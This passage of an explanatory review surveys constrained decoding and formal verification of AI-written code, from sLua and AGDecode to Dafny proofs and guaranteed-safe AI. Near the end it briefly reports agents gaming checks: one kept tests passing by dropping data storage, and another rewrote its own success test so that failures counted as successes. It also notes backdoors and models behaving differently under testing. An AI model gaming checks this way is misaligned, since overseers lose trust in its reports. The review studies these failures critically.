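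With masking, it appears in 90%. The decoder allows `is` because some valid program continues that way, however improbable, and the only continuation it then allows is `NaN`. Generating whole programs and discarding the invalid ones keeps the right proportions, but would take about nine attempts per accepted program here, and far more if valid programs are rare.

Biagiola and colleagues measured this effect by calculating the probability the model assigned to each finished program. At the lowest randomness, constrained programs were significantly less probable than unconstrained ones on 22% of tasks, averaged over models, and more probable on 2%. Programs that hit a limit were especially improbable.

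An improbable token can leave the model with text unlike anything in its training data, and it may then repeat itself endlessly. In an example from Mündler and colleagues, CodeLlama started to call `.sort` on a number. The decoder blocked the call, and the model instead wrote `.toString` followed by an endless chain of conversions. Most of the remaining compile errors in their tests came from programs the model never finished.

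A decoder could force the program to end, because the checker can always complete an expression with a constant such as `0`. The guarantee would then no longer depend on the model finishing the program by itself. But a function that breaks off halfway and returns `0` may be worse than one that doesn't compile, since nobody gets an error message.

### Scripts that always finish and never crash

A program with correct types can still crash or run forever. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, rule out both for scripts in a video game, where a model invents new abilities during play and no programmer can check them. To avoid the undecidability that also limits proofs about closed loops, they designed a restricted language, sLua, in which every program stops. It is a variant of the scripting language Lua with these limits:

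- Loops have a maximum number of repetitions, and functions can't call themselves. The game also limits how deeply one effect can trigger another.
- Every variable has a declared type, and there are no lists that grow while the script runs.
- Scripts never handle a missing object. A script that wants to weaken a poisoned enemy passes a piece of code to the game, which runs that code only if the enemy is poisoned.

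The decoder uses a tree of small parsers, one for each kind of construct, such as a loop or a numerical expression. Each parser receives the names and types available at that point, and together they produce a pattern that the next stretch of text must match. Since Li and colleagues designed the language and the checker together, the checker can accept every valid program. The remaining mismatch is that the model learned ordinary Lua, so the prompt explains sLua and includes examples.

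The theorem covers finished scripts:

- A: the game's functions behave as the proof assumes, the translation from sLua to Lua is correct, and the model reaches the end of the script.
- X: all prompts and all model outputs.
- P: the script stops and causes no runtime errors.

In the test, each run had to produce four abilities and up to four lasting effects on a given theme, such as magic that combines ice and poison. Each method had 80 runs. Constrained decoding with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder had the highest success rate, and it failed only when a script passed the limit of 1,500 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model at the time, judged the quality of the results. When each method could retry after an error, 33 constrained runs scored 90 or more out of 100, compared with 38 unconstrained runs by Claude. Claude may have favoured its own work, so the difference is weak evidence that its results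 were better.

Generation slowed from 18.9 to 7.6 tokens per second, not counting the time the parsers take to update. That speed is acceptable for short scripts, but the language is too limited for most other software.

### Rules that the user can program

Writing a new checker for every rule is a lot of work. ChopChop, a system by Nagy and colleagues, instead takes a grammar and a *pruner*, a function that removes unwanted programs from a set. After each token, the system computes the set of all programs that begin with the text so far. This set is usually infinite, but a finite description can represent it by referring back to itself, as in "a sum is a number, or a sum plus a number". The pruner works on that description, and the system accepts the token if any programs remain.

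Suppose the output must be a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and the text so far is `1+2`. The decoder blocks a plus sign because it would complete the even number 2, leaving no valid way to finish the program. It allows another `2` because the text could still become `1+221`.

Nagy and colleagues first used this for refactoring, or rewriting a program without changing what it does. The user supplies rules such as "x + y equals y + x", and the decoder permits only programs that these rules can derive from the original. Equivalence to the original is a much stronger property than type correctness, but it requires a correct program to start from. The team tested three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on ten expressions in a small language, at five levels of randomness. When prompted to mark where their code began and ended, the models produced an equivalent program in 26 of 150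 attempts without constraints, 39 with the grammar alone and 124 with the pruner. The language was unfamiliar to the models, which made the unconstrained baseline unusually weak.

Their second pruner enforces types in a small part of TypeScript. On 72 tasks that can be solved within this part, the share of programs that compiled was 72% without constraints, 60% with the grammar alone, 86% with the pruner and 96% with the checker by Mündler and colleagues. The grammar alone did worse than no constraints because it blocked features that TypeScript allows, the same mismatch as in the palindrome program. The checker by Mündler and colleagues is more specialised than the pruner and covers more of the language.

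This pruner sometimes lets through a beginning that has no valid ending, because no finite description of this kind captures exactly the correctly typed programs. The system also checks the finished program, so the guarantee still holds, but generation reaches more dead ends. A model can also reach a dead end when the pruner is right. In one example, a model declared a variable as constant and later tried to decrease its value. The declaration was valid, and by the time the decoder could block the decrease, the rest of the program depended on changing that variable. Nagy and colleagues observed that models typically can't recover from such conflicts and fill the remaining space with comments or useless arithmetic.

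They call the overhead small, but for the largest model the TypeScript pruner added 107 to 173 milliseconds per token to the model's own 81, so generation took two to three times as long.

#### Handing the question to a solver

Some rules depend on the values that variables can take. Consider this beginning of a C function with an input `num`:

`int *x = malloc(sizeof(int)); *x = 16 / num;`

`malloc` requests memory and returns a null pointer if none is available, so writing to `*x` may be an error. The division fails if `num` is zero. Later code cannot undo either mistake, so the decoder must block the write and the division unless earlier code has ruled out both a null pointer and a zero `num`.

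*AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) presents AGDecode, a decoder that attaches a logical condition to each grammar rule, such as "the divisor is not zero" for division. It represents the unwritten parts of the program as holes and translates everything into formulas. A general-purpose solver then checks whether the holes can be filled so that every condition holds on every path through the program. The researchers applied this to a subset of C, with rules against null pointers, division by zero and variables without a value. In one function, the decoder let the model read from an array `arr` because the first line, `assert(arr)`, had ruled out a null pointer. When the researchers removed that line, the decoder blocked the opening bracket of `arr[`.

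The guarantee depends heavily on the solver:

- A: the conditions describe C correctly, the solver answers every query or the decoder rejects the token when it doesn't, and the model reaches the end of the program.
- X: all model outputs.
- P: the finished program contains none of the three errors.

The experiments didn't meet the second assumption, because 23% of queries across 77 tasks with CodeLlama 13B reached the five-second limit, and the decoder accepted those tokens unchecked. A later query covers the whole text and can confirm them. But if it finds an error, the system can't go back, and any of the unchecked tokens may have caused it. Rejecting tokens whose queries time out would restore the guarantee but block valid code. The rules also don't include a full model of memory, so they don't establish memory safety in general.

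Maghera and colleagues don't report how many programs were finished or correct, so the experiments show that the method can catch these errors but not how useful the resulting code is. The solver typically took one to two seconds to confirm a token, which is far too slow to do for every token. The hardest queries came in the middle of an expression. After `arr[i`, for example, the index could still become `i + 1`, `i * 2` or a longer name that starts with `i`. Most of these possibilities are gone once the statement is complete, so the researchers suggest checking each completed statement and going back if it fails.

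Backtracking would also help with pointers. If the model has written `arr` and the decoder blocks the bracket, the model can still turn the line into a test such as `arr == NULL`. But if it has written `*`, it must next write a pointer that is safe to read, and when the program had not yet checked any pointer, the attempt almost always failed.

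## Why a program's behaviour is harder to constrain than a motor command

A decoder can keep a language model from writing code that divides by zero, but a program without such errors can still delete the wrong files. The case for thinking that behaviour is harder to constrain than torque has four premises:

- A forbidden command has a nearest allowed command, but a faulty program has no nearest correct program.
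- No algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves as required.
- Torque limits are short and known, but people rarely write down what a program should do.
- A program's effects depend on other software and on people.

Each contains some truth, but they don't matter equally.

### No nearest correct program

Projection works because commands are lists of numbers, and nearby numbers produce nearly the same motion. When a layer replaces a forbidden torque with the nearest allowed one, it preserves most of the original command's effect.

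The number of characters that differ between two programs is a poor measure of how differently they behave. Changing `<` to `<=` in a loop can make a program read past the end of a list, while two sorting programs with no lines in common can return the same result for every list. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) turned 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects into tasks, each with a formal specification and a proven solution. They use the sensitivity of programs to small changes to test each specification: they change one operator at a time in the proven solution and require most of the altered versions to fail verification.

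Another possible distance is the share of inputs for which two programs give different outputs. This measures behaviour, but if each input has only one right output, as when sorting numbers, all correct programs behave identically. The nearest correct behaviour is then the same for every faulty program, and finding it means solving the original task. Correct programs also don't form a convex set the way allowed torques do, because two sorting programs have no midpoint that could be checked for correctness, whereas the midpoint between two allowed torques is itself an allowed torque.

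Projecting a motor command onto a non-empty convex set of allowed commands always gives an allowed command. Programmers and language models routinely repair faulty code, but each repair is a new attempt that may fail.

When a program only returns a result, its output may be easier to constrain than its text. A short wrapper can check that a generated sorting program has returned the right items in the right order, and run a trusted older program if it hasn't. If the wrapper also enforces a time limit, the combination sorts correctly whatever the model wrote, much as an arm with a stored braking motion stays safe whatever its network outputs. The wrapper doesn't help if the generated program sends emails or deletes files, because those actions happen before the check. Many tasks also have no trusted program to fall back on.

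### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers properties that depend only on what a program computes, such as whether it sorts every list, but not properties of its text, such as whether it contains a loop. If some programs have a covered property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

The proof for sorting is short. Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program sorts every list. Take any program Q that needs no input, and build a new program that does the following:

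1. Run Q and ignore its result.
2. Sort the list.

The new program sorts every list if Q stops, but never reaches the second step if Q runs forever. We could therefore tell from the checker's answer whether Q stops, which no algorithm can decide for every Q. The same obstacle limits proofs about closed loops that may run forever, but not proofs about a single pass through a neural network.

But a check can be useful without giving an answer for every program. A type checker avoids the theorem's limit by rejecting some programs that would have run correctly. A user can also demand a proof with each program and reject the program if the proof fails. Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one can be extremely hard, because each step must follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule. Researchers call this approach proof-carrying code, a term that *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*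 (Komendantskaya, 2025) traces to George Necula's work almost three decades earlier.

In any proof system, some correct programs have no proof. This rarely matters for generated code, because the model only has to write one program that it can prove correct, and it can choose a design that makes the proof easy. Rice's theorem explains why every checker must reject some correct programs, but it is the weakest of the four premises because it doesn't prevent anyone from getting a correct program with a guarantee.

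The user has to trust the checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a soundness bug in the proof system Lean, a kind of bug that can let a false statement pass. The post still considers Lean code an important signal, but recommends running some tests first if an AI wrote the code. Verifiers for neural networks have bugs too. Komendantskaya describes a remedy in which the verifier also outputs evidence for a much simpler program to check. Researchers have built such a checker for the verifier Marabou and proved the checker correct.

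### Code that comes with a proof

Much of the work on verified code generation uses Dafny, Verus or Lean. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, Verus verifies programs in the language Rust, and Lean can express both programs and proofs. In each, a specification can take the form of a *contract*. Its precondition (Pre) says which inputs the program must handle, and its postcondition (Post) says what must be true of the output. The verifier tries to prove the statement

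{Pre} C {Post}

which means that if an input satisfies Pre and the program C finishes, the output satisfies Post. Dafny and Verus leave most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, but the solver needs hints, such as a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop. For a program that searches a list for its largest number, the hint is that the current candidate is at least as large as every number so far. In Lean, the model usually writes the proof steps itself.

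The guarantee has this form:

- A: the verifier and the compiler are correct, and all other code that the program calls behaves as described.
- X: all inputs that satisfy the precondition.
- P: if the program finishes, its output satisfies the postcondition.

Tests guarantee much less. Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 fix their 500 bugs without a specification, and 85.0% of its fixes passed every hidden test. AI auditors then searched for inputs on which a fix behaved differently from the official one, and only 58.2% of the fixes survived. Some of the differences may be harmless, since a bug report can leave details open, but real errors can clearly go undetected on inputs that no test covers.

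Models have become good at proving that a program meets a specification someone else has written. In the benchmark DafnyBench, a model has to restore hints that were removed from finished Dafny programs. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best success rate of a single model rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% in a later one. About 96% of the tasks were solved by at least one model in the later study.

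The largest projects of 2026 go far beyond such exercises. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that AI agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging service Signal, down to machine instructions. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says these proofs total about 180 million lines.

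The researchers didn't have to work out what each library should do. They started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash, and proved that no such input exists. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the scope, which fits the usual form:

- A: the mathematical model of the processor and of Linux is accurate, and the proof checker is correct.
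- X: all inputs under 64 megabytes at 239 entry points.
- P: the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

The requirement that a program never crash resembles a torque limit, because it is short, known in advance and much the same for every program. Like a torque limit, it also permits a lot of wrong behaviour. A file-reading library that rejected every file would satisfy it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) addresses errors that this requirement misses, in which software breaks the unwritten rules of how it should work. These errors rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

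### Writing down what the program should do

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

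Language models make this kind of mistake when they write specifications. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex had to specify pairs of numbers with no common factor greater than 1. Its specification required only that the numbers were not both even, which allows 3 and 6. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that should return a shortest list from a collection. The generated contract required the list to have the right length but not to come from the collection. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9].

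Wang and colleagues compare each generated contract with a reference contract (Pre₀, Post₀) by trying to prove four implications:

1. Pre₀ ⇒ Pre: the generated contract covers every required input.
2. Post ⇒ Post₀: it promises everything that the reference promises.
3. Pre ⇒ Pre₀: it covers no additional inputs.
4. Post₀ ⇒ Post: it promises nothing additional.

The contract that accepts [9] fails the second. They also look for contracts that are trivially true and test each contract on known right and wrong outputs. Only 42.3% of the generated programs that Verus accepted passed all three kinds of check. That figure is somewhat pessimistic, because the solver can't always prove that two equivalent contracts are equivalent. The reference contracts weren't fully reliable either. Wang and colleagues selected 61 of the 762 for review and labelled 36 of those as probably defective.

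A high verification rate can therefore be weak evidence that programs are correct. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reran an existing method for generating Dafny programs and found that Dafny accepted 99.1% of them. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked little more than that they were well formed and would finish. The method's example prompt contained no postcondition, and the model copied its style.

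#### Proving compared with specifying

*SWE-Proof* separates the two skills best, because the same model attempted the same 500 tasks with and without a correct specification. In the first two rows of the table, a task counts as solved only if the fix passes the hidden tests, a verifier accepts the proven version, and AI judges agree that the two versions match. The last row comes from a separate experiment in which auditors examined only the specification. Each of the three columns shows results for one verification system.

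| | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with the model's own specification | 84.0% | 85.4% | 84.6% |
| Solved with a correct specification supplied | 95.0% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Model's own specification passes the audit | 46.0% | 60.0% | 61.4% |

The model achieved 85.0% without a specification and did no better when it wrote and proved its own. A correct specification raised the result by ten percentage points, but it also revealed which functions needed changing. Ma and colleagues estimate that this hint accounts for about three of those points.

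The model's specifications usually described individual functions correctly but covered too few of them. A real fix often involves several functions, and the proof doesn't constrain the ones the specification leaves out. Even when the fix passed the hidden tests, about half of the model's own specifications failed the audit.

Success rates are much lower on a benchmark of competition problems where the model must write the specification, code and proof, and get all three right. Vempaty and colleagues reached 7.79% with a system built on Claude Opus 4.7. The best earlier result was 5.51%, for GPT-5.5, though the two had different computing budgets. Only two of the eight benchmarks that *P³* (2026) compares ask the model to write the specification.

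Some results are better. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), 150 generated specifications were equivalent to the reference and only three contradicted the problem. Models seem to do well on self-contained, precisely described problems, but bug reports in large projects are neither self-contained nor precise.

#### Checking a specification

No proof can establish that a formal specification matches an English request, because the request isn't formal, but other checks can catch many errors. Amster and colleagues have one model translate the specification back into English without being given the request, and a second model compares the two texts. In one case, the request was to remove the first element of a list, and the translation showed that the specification removed the last. The method scored 88% to 93% across four formal languages, where the score is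 the average of the share of good specifications accepted and the share of bad ones rejected. A single model given both the request and the specification scored 80% to 84%.

It also seems safer to write the specification before the code exists. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that models shown a faulty program along with the request often wrote specifications that fitted the fault, so the faulty program passed.

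Ordinary tests remain useful even after a proof. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI-written code for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme. The specification packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The proofs still succeeded, and only test cases for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that verifies software, conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that specifications and models become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. The evidence supports this conclusion and makes the missing specification the strongest of the four premises.

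### Effects outside the program

In one of the bugs in *SWE-Proof*, a Python charting library sometimes cut off the top of a histogram. The specification requires the frame to contain every point. It also requires each of the four sides to touch at least one point, because otherwise an enormous frame would meet the specification. The corrected code calls an older function that returns the points. Ma and colleagues assume that this function returns exactly the right points, because verifying every function that the new code calls, directly or indirectly, would be far too much work. They test such assumptions on many inputs.

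A guarantee about a program depends on these assumptions just as a guarantee about a robot depends on the equations of motion, and they can be wrong in the same way. They are easier to check for software, though, because a program's surroundings are largely other programs, which a computer can run thousands of times or verify in turn. A motor's friction, by contrast, has to be measured. Within a computer, establishing the fourth premise is therefore mostly a matter of effort, as the proofs about Signal's machine instructions show.

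Some effects don't appear in a program's output. In *AxDafny* (2026), the system produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming problems. Only six of these passed the original tests, because 44 ran too slowly and two used too much memory. Translating them from Dafny to Python probably slowed them down. Their specifications covered the answer but not the time it took. Storage is also easy to overlook. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed the tests.

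People are harder to include in a guarantee than other software is. A proof can show that a program for reminding customers of unpaid bills sends one message to each customer on its list, but the program's database doesn't record whether a customer paid in cash this morning or has died.

### When the generated program controls a robot

Language models also write programs for robots, where the specification is incomplete and the physical world is uncertain. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *When the World Is the Test Suite*. Their running example is a household robot that has to put a moka pot on the stove. The model writes a program that finds the pot in the camera image, grasps it by the handle, moves it above the burner and lets go. If the gripper misses the handle, the model reads the record of the attempt, edits the program and tries again. On one set of simulated tasks,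 a system that used such records and a library of earlier repairs raised the success rate from 14% to 62%.

This kind of repair requires reliably judging whether each attempt succeeded, but the instruction doesn't define success. It leaves open whether the pot must stand upright, or whether the arm may push a cup aside on the way. In one analysis of failed attempts, about a quarter involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it. Success tests that a model writes for itself can be badly wrong. One agent adjusted its test on 16 attempts, and the test then counted 699 later attempts as successes, although 91% of them had failed.

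Formal checks have both problems. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translated planning problems from English into a formal language, 94.4% of the results were solvable but only 24.8% described the right problem. Newer models would probably do better. Even a program verified against a correct specification can act unsafely if a sensor misreports the robot's surroundings or an action has an unexpected effect.

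Li and colleagues also describe programs for factory controllers, where checking a program's text can reveal little about how it will run. On 65 tasks, several methods scored within ten points of one another when a checker looked only at the structure of their programs. When the programs ran on a live controller, the best method scored 52.2 and the others averaged between 22.4 and 31.4.

The more dependable protection is outside the program. In 110 simulated trials designed to make a drone leave its permitted zone, the model declined 48 of the commands, and a server between the model and the drone blocked the other 62. Li and colleagues consider small, stable requirements, such as permitted zones and speed limits, easier to specify and enforce than the intent of a new instruction, provided the position estimates are good enough. The constraint layers for robot arms can provide this protection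 without modification, because they work the same way whether a command comes from a neural network or generated code.

Such a layer doesn't check whether the task itself is harmful, and a robot can do a lot of harm while staying within its speed limit. In simulations, seven leading models refused 73% of harmful robot instructions when they answered in text, but only 25% when they wrote a program to carry them out.

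### Could the same guarantees cover general AI?

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to AI systems in general, using a specification of acceptable effects, a model of the world and a verifier. They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. Someone could hide a backdoor that is practically impossible to find without knowing its trigger, and a system might behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

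Their definition of a guarantee covers a proof that nothing bad will happen, a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, and an estimate of such a limit that becomes accurate as computing time grows. They acknowledge that "harm" is hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once or a probability distribution over specifications.

Critics object that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. NASA's engineers formally verified parts of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but those proofs covered errors in the code, not whether the rover would land safely. Makers of self-driving cars have a strong commercial incentive to prove that their cars won't crash, but none has done so. The objection is stronger for biology. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people might require simulating a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation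 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even a perfect simulation would need measurements of the body's starting state that nobody can make.

Defenders reply that useful guarantees can be much narrower. A machine that makes DNA can reject every sequence on a list of known pathogens without a model of the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues also don't ask for a world model that predicts exactly what will happen, only one that errs on the side of including too many possible outcomes. The braking programs that protect people near robot arms already work this way.

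Critics can answer that a list of known pathogens leaves out new ones, which may be the most dangerous. But a model that includes too many possibilities can rule out too many actions. A robot arm can still operate when its model covers every movement a nearby person could make, because a person can move only so far in half a second. Nothing comparable limits what readers might do with a chatbot's answer to a political question, so a model that covered every possibility would rule out almost every answer. And if the limit on the probability of harm comes from an uncertain model, it is an estimate rather than a guarantee.

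The two sides disagree mainly about systems that advise people, write software or act in many settings, and less about narrow devices. The critics have the better case on these broader systems for now, because nobody has produced a suitable specification or world model for them. The critics' prediction that advances in AI would come too late to help looks weaker than it did, since AI systems now write proofs millions of lines long. But AI systems have made much less progress on specifications, and a longer proof doesn't make a model of the physical world more accurate.
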